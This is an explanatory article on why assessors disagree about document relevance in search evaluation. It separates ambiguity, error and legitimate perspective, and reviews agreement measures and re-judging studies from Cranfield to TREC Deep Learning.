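# Separating ambiguity, annotator error and legitimate perspective in disagreements about relevance

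## What is a relevance judgment, and why might two people judge differently?

A relevance judgment is a label that records whether, or how well, a document meets someone's request for information. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, collect these labels in bulk and use them as an answer key to compare systems. Developers also train ranking models on them. The assessor who supplies a label may be a subject expert, a paid crowd worker, an ordinary user or, more recently, a large language model.

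Two assessors often label the same document differently for the same request. They may have understood the request differently, or one of them may have made a mistake. They may also have understood the request the same way and read carefully, but still disagree about what would help the person who made it. These causes call for different remedies, and a file with one label per document does not show which one caused a disagreement.

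### One search, judged

Request 351 at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992, is titled "Falkland petroleum exploration". UMBC's *Test Collections*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces it in full. Its one-sentence description is a question about what information exists on petroleum exploration in the South Atlantic near the Falkland Islands. The request also has a narrative, which is TREC's name for a written statement of what the person wants and what counts as relevant. Under this narrative, any document that discusses exploration near the islands is relevant, and documents about exploration in continental South America are not.

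Suppose an assessor is looking for news stories about oil exploration around the islands. A story about a test well north of the islands is plainly relevant. A story about drilling in Patagonia is not, although it shares most of its vocabulary with the first. A third story is about a quarrel over fishing rights, but its last paragraph mentions that a survey ship has been looking for oil in the same waters. NIST's *Data* (2000) tells assessors to imagine writing a report on the subject and to call a document relevant if they would use information from it, however small the useful part. Under that rule, the fishing story is relevant. An equally attentive assessor who assumed that a document should be mainly about oil would have left it out.

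Relevance is judged against the need behind a query, and the query's words are only a clue to that need. Stanford NLP Group's *Information retrieval system evaluation*, a section of a standard textbook, gives the example of somebody who wants to know whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attack more than white wine does, and who types "wine", "red", "white", "heart" and "attack". A document can contain all five words without addressing that question. The textbook's other example is the one-word query "python", from somebody who may want a pet snake or a programming language. An assessor who sees only the query can't tell which one the searcher wants.

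### How researchers build a test collection

To compare search systems, researchers need many such judgments on fixed material. A test collection consists of documents, requests (which TREC calls topics) and the relevance judgments that link the two. The method goes back to experiments at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, whose collection held 1,400 documents and 225 requests, few enough for people to judge every pairing. According to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*, TREC's standard collections usually contain 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which make too many pairings for people to judge them all.

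TREC therefore uses pooling. Participating teams run their systems and send NIST a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST takes the top documents from every list, usually the first 100, merges them into a pool without duplicates, and gives the pool to a human assessor. Everything outside the pool counts as not relevant. The pool still catches enough of the relevant material to compare systems fairly, because it draws on many systems and each ranks the documents most likely to be relevant first. Researchers can then keep scoring new systems against the same judgments for years.

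*LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and Shah, 2025) reports that 129 systems produced a pool of more than 86,000 documents for the 50 topics of TREC-8, and that judging them took over 700 assessor hours and cost about $15,000. Assessors therefore spent roughly half a minute on each document on average, a pace that makes some slips likely.

A newer kind of collection gives assessors less information about each query. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes one made for testing neural search models on 8.8 million short passages. Its queries come from Bing search logs and have no description or narrative, so the assessor sees only a single line of text. NIST pooled the top ten results from each system, then used HiCAL, a program that learns from the judgments made so far, to propose more passages. One assessor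 judged each topic and could change earlier judgments at any time. The finished passage collection has 43 queries and 9,260 judgments.

Traditional TREC labels are binary: relevant or not. The 2019 passages received one of four grades.

- Grade 3, "perfectly relevant": the passage is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.
- Grade 2, "highly relevant": it has some answer, but one that may be unclear or buried in other material.
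- Grade 1, "related": it seems to be on the topic but does not answer the query.
- Grade 0, "irrelevant": it has nothing to do with the query.

When Craswell and colleagues needed a yes-or-no judgment for passages, they counted only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. For whole documents in the same track, they also counted grade 1, which was labelled "relevant" and meant that the document had some information, though possibly very little.

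Judgments also depend on who makes them. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, lists four kinds of judge: the person who asked, a subject specialist standing in for that person, an information professional such as a librarian, and a bystander such as a student given the task. Experimenters use the people who asked least often, because they are the hardest to recruit. Clough and Sanderson, in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections*, note that the assessor is commonly the person who wrote the topic, which narrows the gap between asker and judge. When a query comes from a log, the assessor has to guess what a stranger needed.

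### On the topic, or useful to somebody

Test collections mostly record whether a document is on the topic, not whether it would help a particular person. Saracevic (2007), a review of three decades of writing on relevance, reports a nested scheme by the information scientist Dagobert Soergel. A document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question. It is pertinent if this user can also understand and use it, and it has utility if it also tells the user something new. A technical survey of the seabed around the Falklands is topically relevant for everyone who submits request 351. It is pertinent only to readers who know some geology, and it has utility only for those of them who have not already read it.

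Others reject the nesting and hold that a document can matter to someone without being on the topic. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pages that people clicked during searches by high or low relevance and high or low usefulness. Pages with low relevance and high usefulness match the query badly but still help the person finish the task behind it. Soergel's scheme has no room for such pages, unless one measures the topic by the task instead of the query. In the search logs used for this comparison, outsiders had rated relevance and the searchers had rated usefulness, which is sensible because outsiders seldom know the searcher's situation. But if the instructions don't specify which question to answer, one assessor may ask "is this about it?" and another "would this help?", and both will be following the instructions.

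### Ambiguity, error and perspective

Disagreements about relevance can be sorted by what would resolve them. A disagreement is due to ambiguity if it would disappear once the request, the label definitions or the document's context were fully specified. An error is a judgment that the annotator would withdraw after a careful second look, with the same understanding of the task. Perspective is a stable, reasoned difference of view that remains after the task is clear and errors are corrected.

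For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues had a group of retrieval researchers rejudge part of a 2019 test collection. One query in their ten-topic pilot, "dog day afternoon meaning", was hard to interpret without wider context because the searcher might want the meaning of the phrase or of the film with that title.

Two assessors might judge the same passage, which explains that the "dog days" are the hottest weeks of summer. One thinks the request is about the phrase and gives the passage a 3. The other thinks it is about the film, a 1975 drama about a bank robbery, and gives the passage a 0. The request is then expanded to say that the searcher has heard the expression and wonders what it means. If the second assessor then changes the score to 3, the disagreement was caused by ambiguity. Neither assessor had made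 a mistake, and they had disagreed only about what the searcher was asking.

Zhu, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2022), in *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree*, told assessors in advance what each of 30 short queries meant. For example, "jaguar" meant the animal, "matrix" the mathematical concept and "apple" the computer company. Assessors could also answer that a search result held too little information for a decision, so they didn't have to guess. Documents can be underspecified too. For the query "do goldfish grow", Parry and colleagues found passages that referred to their subject only as "it" or "they". Some assessors inferred from context that these passages were about goldfish, and others refused to.

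Error can still cause disagreement when both assessors know that the searcher means the film. A passage opens with three sentences on summer heat and reaches the robbery in the fourth. One assessor, working quickly, stops after the third and enters a 0. Given the passage again with no new instructions, she reads on and changes her grade. It matters that nobody tells her what her colleague chose, because an assessor who changes her grade after hearing that an expert disagrees may only be deferring, which doesn't show that she had made a mistake.

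Differences in perspective would remain even without ambiguity or error. Suppose both assessors agree that the searcher wants to know what the film's title means, and both have read the whole passage, which gives the dictionary sense of "dog days" and adds that the robbery takes place in the August heat. One considers this the exact answer. The other thinks that a person who asks about a title wants to know what it conveys about the characters, and gives the passage a 1. Both can defend their grades and would give the same ones again a week later.

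Ambiguity and perspective are distinct only if "specifying the task" is limited to stating facts about the need that the searcher could confirm and saying what the labels mean. Without that limit, all perspective could be called ambiguity, because a narrative with enough clauses can dictate the grade of every document in the pool. One more line of instruction ("literal explanations are enough") would end the dispute over the title, for example. But when the need is already plain, a clause that picks one of two reasonable opinions only imposes an answer. If we could ask the searcher and she said that the literal meaning was all she wanted, the dispute over the title would turn out to have been ambiguity. Disputes over whether an explanation is good enough, or a source trustworthy, would often remain after we asked her. So would disputes about a judgment that has to serve many searchers who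 want different things. For a query taken from a log, there is no searcher to ask, and some cases will stay undecided.

### A strict assessor and a novice

An assessor may put passages in the same order as her colleague but grade each of them one step lower. The usual suspected cause is the wording of the grades, which may not make clear how unclear an answer must be to drop from 3 to 2. In the pilot by Parry and colleagues, assessors were unsure what separates a relevant text from a highly relevant one. They gave grade 3 to about 12 percent of passages and grade 2 to about 11 percent, whereas the original NIST labels gave those grades to 1.5 and 31 percent. Showing both people worked examples of every grade would help identify the cause. If the gap closes, the labels were ambiguous. If the stricter assessor understands the examples, still demands more of a 3 and can say why, she has a perspective.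 If she marks low only out of habit, the disagreement fits none of the definitions well, because she has no reasons to offer and no grade she would withdraw as a mistake.

An assessor who seems strict from the grades alone can also have read the request differently. One query in the re-judged collection was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control). One assessor imagined the searcher as a patient's brother or sister, anxious about what lay ahead. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between the two conditions, and on that reading almost nothing in the pool was relevant.

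A novice's judgment is harder to classify. In the example of red wine and heart attacks, suppose a passage describes how compounds from grape skins affect blood vessels but never mentions wine. An expert marks it relevant because she knows that red wine ferments with the skins and white wine mostly without them. A novice marks it irrelevant, and does so again after rereading it carefully. Read literally, the test for error doesn't count his label as an error, because he kept it after a careful second look. It seems sensible to let that second look include finding out what the passage means. Parry and colleagues allowed this by giving their assessors a search engine for reading up on unfamiliar topics. If the novice withdraws his label once somebody has explained about the skins, it was an error caused by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of attention.

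But he may answer that he now sees the connection, and that a person like him still could not have used the passage. In Soergel's terms, he grants that the passage is on the topic but denies that it is pertinent. Who is right then depends on whom the judgment is for. If the request leaves this out, the disagreement is due to ambiguity, which a line such as "the searcher has no scientific training" would remove. Clough and Sanderson note that an assessor's expertise affects the judgments, but it does not follow from the definitions that the expert's label is correct for every searcher.

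### Overlap, kappa and nDCG

Two measures of agreement recur throughout the literature. Suppose two assessors, A and B, each label the same 100 documents.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not relevant | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They give the same label to 10 + 70 documents, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Most of that agreement comes from the 70 documents that neither called relevant. Overlap excludes those documents and divides the number both call relevant by the number at least one calls relevant, which here is 10/30, or 0.33.

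Kappa keeps all the matches and corrects for the ones that chance would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the raw agreement and P(E) is the agreement expected by chance. Each assessor calls 20 percent of the documents relevant. If they did so at random, both would say "relevant" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the documents and "not relevant" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so P(E) is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The rule of thumb in Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance* is that kappa above 0.8 is good, 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation.

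Kappa depends on which documents are in the pool, even when the assessors' existing judgments stay the same. Adding 900 documents that both reject at a glance raises raw agreement to 0.98 and kappa to 0.49, but overlap stays at 0.33.

The last measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), scores search systems instead of assessors. It treats the grade of each document in a ranked list as a gain, reduces that gain more the lower the document ranks (commonly by dividing it by log₂(rank + 1)), and adds up the results. Dividing that sum by the sum for the best possible order gives a score from 0 to 1. Craswell and colleagues made nDCG over the first ten results their main score because it uses all four grades and focuses on the results users see first.

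A system's score depends on the assessor's grades. Suppose a system responds to the query "dog day afternoon meaning" with a passage on the phrase at rank 1 and a passage on the film at rank 2. Its nDCG is 1 if the assessor grades them 3 and 0, but 0.63 if the assessor grades them 0 and 3. In an average over 43 queries, that difference changes the system's overall score by less than 0.01.

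## How much do assessors disagree, and does it change which search system wins?

Two assessors who judge the same documents for the same request usually agree on fewer than half of the documents that either calls relevant. Yet search systems rank in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels are used to score them. Experiments since the 1960s have mostly confirmed both findings, though the exceptions matter more for some modern systems.

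### Judging the same documents twice

*Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1969) reports an early test. As Saracevic describes it, eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science. Each person judged the abstracts for their own queries and then for six queries written by someone else. The overlap between the query writers' judgments and the outsiders' was about 30 percent. Lesk and Salton compared three retrieval methods using four sets of relevance judgments: the query writers', the outsiders', the documents both accepted, and the documents either accepted. The methods ranked in the same order with all four sets. This is fairly weak evidence that disagreement leaves rankings unchanged, since three methods can be ordered in only six ways.

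Later experiments compared more methods. In 1970 Cyril Cleverdon, who had led the Cranfield tests, had three aerodynamics experts re-judge documents for 42 questions and used their labels to rank 19 indexing languages. The new rankings correlated with the original one at 0.92 to 0.94. Robert Burgin's 1992 study used 1,239 documents on cystic fibrosis and 100 queries, with separate judgments from the query's author, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Agreement among the four sets of judgments was about 40 percent. Burgin found that changing the set made no noticeable difference to the average performance of six ways of representing documents, but made many differences on individual queries.

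*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) settled the question for most of the field. Each TREC-4 topic already had labels from the person who wrote it. Two more TREC assessors independently re-judged up to 200 of the documents that the topic's writer had labeled relevant and up to 200 of the others. The overlap with the original labels was 0.42 for one set of new labels and 0.49 for the other. All three assessors agreed on only about 30 percent of the documents that any of them had labeled relevant.

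Even these figures overstate how much assessors agree. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that the re-judged sample held about 91 percent of the documents the author had accepted but only 14 percent of those the author had rejected. The count therefore missed many documents that a second assessor would have accepted. When extrapolated to the whole pool, the overlaps fall to 0.30 and 0.35.

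Part of the gap arises because the person who wrote a topic knows what she meant, whereas a second assessor has only the written request and, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) puts it, judges against an interpretation of it. The book also mentions more mundane causes, such as tired assessors misreading.

### Counting the swaps

Voorhees scored 33 systems by mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks relevant documents early. She repeated this with many answer keys, each made by using one of the three assessors' judgments for each topic, and compared the resulting system rankings.

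Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how similar two such rankings are. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 33 systems form 528 pairs. Voorhees's mean tau was 0.938, so about 16 pairs changed order on average. The lowest tau was 0.841. She treats rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent and those with a tau below 0.8 as noticeably different, a convention that *NormasTCU* (2026) adopts for a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese.

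Changing the assessor usually doesn't change which of two systems scores higher, but it can change the scores themselves considerably. Urbano, Marrero and colleagues (2012), in *Overview of EIREX 2010*, note that a system's mean average precision in Voorhees's experiment could move by 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the answer key, when no system scored much above 0.4.

### Why the order holds

One reason is that a change of assessor tends to raise or lower all the systems' scores together. If the new assessor is stricter, every system has fewer relevant documents to find, and most scores fall. The shift cancels when one system's score is subtracted from another's.

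The remaining differences help one system and hurt another, and they tend to cancel over many topics if they are independent. Suppose system A would beat system B by 0.05 on average, and a change of assessor shifts the gap on each topic by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. On a single topic, B would come out ahead about 37 percent of the time (assuming the shifts follow a bell curve and the gap is otherwise constant). The standard deviation of the average shift over T topics is 0.15/√T, which is 0.021 for 50 topics, so B would then come out ahead only about 1 percent of the time.

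With seven topics, B would still win about 19 percent of the time, so small collections should give less stable rankings. Wallis and Thom's 1996 study, one of the few early ones in which the order did change, had seven queries and two retrieval techniques with close scores. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), on searching across languages, reports re-judging only 28 topic-language combinations. For nDCG over the first 20 results, tau was 0.83 for Chinese but 0.65 for another language.

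The effect of disagreement on system rankings also depends on the measure used to score the systems. Urbano and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test at a university in Madrid with 24 systems built by undergraduates. Two students judged each of 16 topics, and two faculty members judged a seventeenth. The mean overlap was 0.42, within the range for TREC's assessors, although it varied from 0.11 to 0.76 on single topics. Tau averaged 0.93 for nDCG over 100 results. For reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, it averaged 0.74 and once fell to 0.46. One changed label can halve a reciprocal rank, whereas a score based on 100 results averages over more labels.

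A high tau can also hide swaps in the comparisons that researchers care about most. Most of the 528 system pairs in Voorhees's experiment differed clearly in score, because the systems ranged from very poor to good. By the averaging argument, swaps should be concentrated among systems with nearly equal scores, and a new method is usually only slightly better than the one it is meant to replace.

A stable ranking does not show that the disagreements were meaningless, because independent differences cancel out whether they come from misreading, different ideas of the request or well-reasoned opinions about what is useful. Averages are also a poor guide to how well a system serves each user. People search one query at a time, and Burgin found that results for individual queries depended on the judge. If half of the people who type a query want one thing and half want another, a system can have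 the best average score while failing one of those halves every time. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) therefore treats a single assessor's label as evidence of how relevant users would find a document on average, and uses a limited number of documents judged by two assessors to estimate how strong that evidence is.

### Errors that don't cancel

The argument from averaging fails if the assessors' differences are all in the same direction. Carterette and Soboroff (2010) examined this in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* for TREC's Million Query track, which used far more topics than usual and fewer judgments per topic. They simulated several types of assessor, including optimists who judge too many documents relevant, pessimists who judge too few relevant, assessors who tire, and assessors whose labels depend on the one they gave before. They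 found that averages were robust but that systematic errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that simulated liberal assessors, who accept too many documents as relevant, disrupted the system rankings, while conservative ones, who accept too few, left them stable. This is probably because relevant documents are rare. In a pool of 1,000 documents with 50 relevant ones, a conservative assessor who wrongly rejects one relevant document in ten still leaves an answer key of 45 documents, all of them correct. A liberal assessor who wrongly accepts one irrelevant document in ten adds 95 false entries to the 50 true ones, so systems earn most of their score by finding irrelevant documents.

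We can't tell from these simulations how common such assessors are, but real judgments have also changed rankings. In the interactive task of TREC's Legal track, where the searches involved a great deal of manual work, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores considerably. Assessors can also affect rankings without making errors. In a later experiment that Saracevic reports, Voorhees had assessors separate highly relevant pages from merely relevant ones on 50 web topics. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. A stricter standard applied to every topic favours some systems over others, and adding topics doesn't remove the effect.

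### Re-judging a collection for neural search

Parry and colleagues tested whether Voorhees's result carried over to TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, which has bare queries, short passages and four relevance grades. It might not have, because her topics came with descriptions and usually narratives, her documents were news stories of several hundred words, and her labels were binary. Eight retrieval researchers worked in four fixed pairs. Both members of a pair judged every topic assigned to them, so each of the 43 topics received two new sets of labels. Without seeing the original grades, they re-judged every passage that NIST had graded 1 or higher and a sample of those graded 0.

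| Agreement across the four pairs | Overlap, two grades | Overlap, four grades | Kappa, two grades | Kappa, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assessors with each other | 0.71–0.89 | 0.42–0.63 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.19–0.27 |
| New assessors and NIST's | 0.45–0.48 | 0.11–0.19 | 0.28–0.31 | 0.11–0.19 |

Agreement is lower on a four-grade scale because assessors have more ways to differ. Two assessors who give a passage a 2 and a 3 both consider it relevant, but they count as disagreeing on the finer scale. The new assessors also tended to grade lower than NIST's had, giving a 1 instead of a 2 or a 0 instead of a 1. They gave a higher grade, usually a 1, to about 13 percent of 800 passages NIST had graded 0.

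The overlaps in the table are not comparable with Voorhees's, because Parry and colleagues divide shared judgments by all judgments, which counts passages that both assessors reject as agreement. The four-grade figures that involve NIST's labels are also odd, because overlap and kappa are identical to two decimals for all four pairs. Under the published definitions, that should happen only if chance agreement were zero. The binary results and the agreement between new assessors are safer to rely on, and they also show that assessors disagree more when grades are finer.

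The ranking of systems was still fairly stable. Tau between the original ranking and those from the new assessors averaged 0.879, so about 6 percent of system pairs changed order. The average was 0.897 when the answer keys could also include NIST's labels. Both averages are slightly below Voorhees's mean and close to her threshold for equivalence.

Lexical systems, which match the words of the query, mostly kept their places under the new labels. Systems based on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of BM25, a standard lexical method, fell significantly. Runs in which it reordered the better list from ColBERT, a neural system, were steadier. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose. Some pairs of systems swapped places frequently despite large differences in nDCG, which independent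 noise would not produce.

Parry and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o is influenced by the order of the passages it receives, so a poor starting list hurts it. This could explain why the starting list matters, but the same bias would also have lowered GPT-4o's score under the old labels. They also suggest that years of development on one popular collection may have fitted some models to its assessors' opinions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a fairly high tau across all systems doesn't guarantee that a particular model will keep its rank.

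### The human ceiling

Parry and colleagues also scored their own assessors as if they were a search system. They ordered each topic's passages by the new grades and calculated nDCG over the first ten results, with NIST's labels as the answer key. Averaging the two assessors' grades gave 0.81, taking the lower grade gave 0.76, and taking the higher gave 0.79. The best rankers scored 0.78 to 0.80, and Parry and colleagues knew of none above 0.81.

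Voorhees had found a similar limit for binary labels. When she treated one assessor's relevant documents as search results and another's as the answer key, about 65 percent of the results were correct, and they included about 65 percent of the documents the second assessor judged relevant. She took this as a practical upper bound on what a system could achieve.

To reach a perfect nDCG of 1, a ranker would have to reproduce the preferences of the one NIST assessor who judged each topic, including preferences that the query doesn't hint at. For the query "dog day afternoon meaning", a ranker scores higher if it puts the assessor's interpretation first, even though this makes it no better for searchers who meant the other one. Rankers can come to match the assessors in this way without being trained on their labels, if researchers keep the designs that score well on the collection and then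 train new models to imitate them. Once a ranker scores above the level that careful outside judges reach, further gains may reflect a closer match to those particular assessors.

A score above 0.81 may also be a real improvement. The 0.81 figure has a margin of about 0.05 either way and comes from only two people per topic. Averaging their grades worked better than taking the lower or the higher, and averaging grades from five or ten people might have worked better still. A ranker that predicted well what most readers would want could then exceed 0.81 without being fitted to the original assessors. Judgments from other assessors would help tell the two cases apart, because a ranker fitted to the original assessors should lose its advantage under the new labels.

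The collection can still separate systems. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) tested 14 rerankers on it and found that they all scored 1, all scored 0, or mostly tied on only 7 percent of queries. Scores differ more on the remaining queries, but each topic has only one assessor's labels, so it is hard to say how many of those differences other readers would recognise.

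## Why can an agreement score not reveal the cause of disagreement?

Collecting several judgments for each document shows how often readers differ, but not why. Researchers calculate agreement scores from the labels alone, and a misread query, a slip and a considered opinion can all produce the same label. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes this point about kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for larger groups of annotators. A low value doesn't show whether the annotators made errors, the task was subjective or the guidelines were too vague.

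### A 6-to-4 split

Ten assessors see the query "jaguar top speed" and a web page about the animal. The page's last paragraph gives the cat's top speed as 80 km/h without citing a source. Six assessors call the page relevant and four call it irrelevant.

Ten annotators may disagree about a page because they read the query differently. If six take it to be about an animal and four about a car, all ten can judge the page correctly for the query they have in mind.

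Four of the ten annotators may instead have made a mistake. All ten knew that the searcher meant the animal and would accept any page that gives its speed, but four stopped reading before the last paragraph and missed it.

The two groups may instead have different standards. In that case, all ten knew the searcher meant the animal and read to the end. Six thought the figure answered the question, but four thought nobody should rely on a figure without a source.

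When six of ten assessors judge the page relevant and four judge it irrelevant, 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree, 15 that it is relevant and six that it is irrelevant. Pairwise agreement is therefore 0.47, whatever caused the split. The majority label is also the same, though it is wrong if the searcher wanted the car. Recruiting more assessors doesn't reveal the cause, because a thousand could split 600 to 400 for any of the same reasons, but other kinds of evidence can help.

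| Further evidence | Different readings | Slips | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assessor writes down what the searcher wants | Statements split 6 to 4 | Statements match | Statements match |
| The same people judge the page again | Labels stay the same | Most of the four change | Labels stay the same |
| The same people judge other pages | The four accept pages about the car | Different people slip each time | The four reject other unsourced pages |

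Repeat judgments can distinguish slips from different readings and from different standards. They can't distinguish different readings from different standards, because an assessor who is sure of either will give the same label again. The written statements can distinguish different readings from both slips and different standards. Labels on other pages can also distinguish readings from standards. People who insist on sources should also reject unsourced pages about volcanoes, whereas people who thought of the car should judge those pages like everyone else.

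Assessors who explain a label after learning that others disagree may invent a reason, so it is better to ask for the reason when they assign the label. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, includes an explanation for each label, which the annotators later rechecked.

Repeat judgments can mislead because an assessor who finds the query "jaguar" ambiguous may think of the animal today and the car next month. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed that an item is probably subjective if people disagree with each other but not with themselves. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. In a test of this proposal, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 disputed items in each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They agreed with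 themselves 74 percent of the time and with each other 67 percent. Two researchers also sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the agreement rates. The sorting was unreliable, since the two researchers' own kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. Still, the experiment gives no support for inferring the cause of disagreement directly from the two rates.

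Patterns across documents can also be hard to interpret. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that annotators who regularly side with each other may only share a rule of thumb or training. A stable split may also be between specialists and novices.

### Splitting the variance

The problem can be stated in terms of variance. The label that an assessor gives a document is a sum of five parts:

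X = μ + A + D + I + e

- μ is the average label over all assessors and documents.
- A is how lenient this assessor generally is.
- D is how relevant assessors in general find this document.
- I is how far this assessor's settled view of this document differs from what A and D would predict.
- e is whatever would change if the same assessor judged the same document again.

If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

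σ²(X) = σ²(A) + σ²(D) + σ²(I) + σ²(e)

The labels in the jaguar example, coded as 1s and 0s, have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With only one document, that figure mixes A, I and e. All of it would be e if every assessor had a 40 percent chance of choosing the wrong label by mistake, and none of it would be e if each assessor would give their own label again when asked a second time.

An assessor's average over many documents gives an estimate of A, and a document's average over many assessors gives an estimate of D. Subtracting both leaves I + e for each assessor and document. If this remainder has a variance of 0.15, all of it could be real disagreement about particular documents (I), or all of it could be random error (e). One judgment per assessor and document cannot separate the two, however many documents are judged.

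A second judgment of the same document by the same assessor can separate σ²(e) from σ²(I). Only e changes between the two judgments, so their difference has a variance of 2σ²(e) if the assessor isn't repeating the first label from memory. If that variance is 0.10, then σ²(e) is 0.05 and σ²(I) is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

This reasoning comes from generalizability theory, which educational testers use to divide the variation in scores among its sources. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives an example in which raters score people's essays on several prompts. The last variance component, 0.12 of a total of 0.64, combines the three-way interaction of person, prompt and rater with every source of error that the design leaves out. More generally, when a study includes only one condition of some kind, researchers can't separate its effects from others. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability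 Theory* (2025), a set of slides from a US association for educational measurement, calls this "the problem of one". Most test collections have this problem because their relevance judgments come from only one occasion.

More elaborate designs still have this problem. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) divides the variance among 31 effects, but it has one observation per combination, so the highest-order interaction still includes the error. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models produced for sentences. Differences between annotators over particular sentences made up 22.9 percent of the variance from random factors, and residual noise 32.6 percent. The study could separate these because each annotator rated several models' emojis for the same sentence. But an annotator's genuine preference for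 one model's emojis for one sentence would still count as noise.

Leaving I and e together often does no harm when comparing search systems. *Test theory for assessing IR test collections* (Bodoff and Li, 2007) proposed using this kind of analysis to decide, for example, whether to pay for more judges or more queries. Averaging over n assessors divides both σ²(I) and σ²(e) by n, so their sum is enough for that decision. Deciding whether a disagreement is worth preserving requires a separate estimate of each.

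Even separate figures would not fully identify the cause of disagreement, because σ²(I) includes variation from people who settled on different meanings of "jaguar", people with different standards, and people who make the same mistake about a document every time.

### The Tall T's game

In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) used a game to test the common inference that low agreement means a question has no right answer. They showed 11 people 25 figures shaped like the letter T and asked which were taller than they were wide. The players were mostly well-known lawyers and judges who worked on e-discovery, the search for electronic documents that a party must hand over in a lawsuit. They could not use a ruler, but every question had a measurable answer because each figure's height and width differed by more than 5 percent.

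Nine of the 25 figures were taller. One player marked 22 figures and two marked none. Pairwise agreement ranged from 12 to 100 percent, and accuracy from 48 to 96 percent. The two players who marked nothing agreed perfectly, yet each was right on only 64 percent of the figures. Players D and H were both 88 percent accurate but agreed on only 76 percent of the figures, because they made different mistakes. On three figures, most players were wrong.

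Grossman and Cormack present these results alongside a real comparison of legal reviewers. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac analysed how seven teams of lawyers judged 12,130 "families", each an email with any attachments. The teams decided whether each family was "responsive", meaning that it met a request for documents. All seven had about three hours of training on the case and the same coding manual. A company had arranged the exercise to choose a review firm, but no firm won because the company found neither of its two law firms' answers good enough to serve as an answer key.

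| | Tall T's | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 11 people | 7 teams |
| Items | 25 figures | 12,130 families |
| Share marked taller or responsive | 0–88% | 23–54% |
| Pairwise agreement | 12–100% | 66–85% |
| Accuracy | 48–96% | Unknown |

The teams were unanimous on 43 percent of families. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70, and average pairwise agreement was 75 percent. Barnett and Godjevac thought these results challenged the idea that every document has a discernible right label. They argued that documents lie on a continuum of relevance and that each team set a different cutoff.

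The game shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the agreement rates. Two reviewers who are each right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, agree on a yes-or-no question with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 75 percent when p is about 0.85. The legal teams' average could therefore come from reviewers who make errors on about 15 percent of documents that all have a right answer, or from reviewers who make no errors but draw the line in different places. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes such arguments as circular because people take variation as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate.

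The teams' totals also show that different thresholds can't explain all the disagreement. If two teams ranked documents identically and differed only in where they drew the line, the more inclusive team would accept everything the other accepted. Teams B and D came close to this pattern, since B accepted about 3,980 of the roughly 4,180 families they disagreed on. Teams D and E were both strict, but E accepted about 1,440 families that D rejected, and D accepted about 950 that E rejected. A difference in thresholds can also have more than one cause. Team B may have been more inclusive because the manual was vague, because its lawyers misunderstood the manual, or because they took a broader view of what the company owed its opponent. No reviewer judged the same families twice, so there is no measure of how stable the decisions were.

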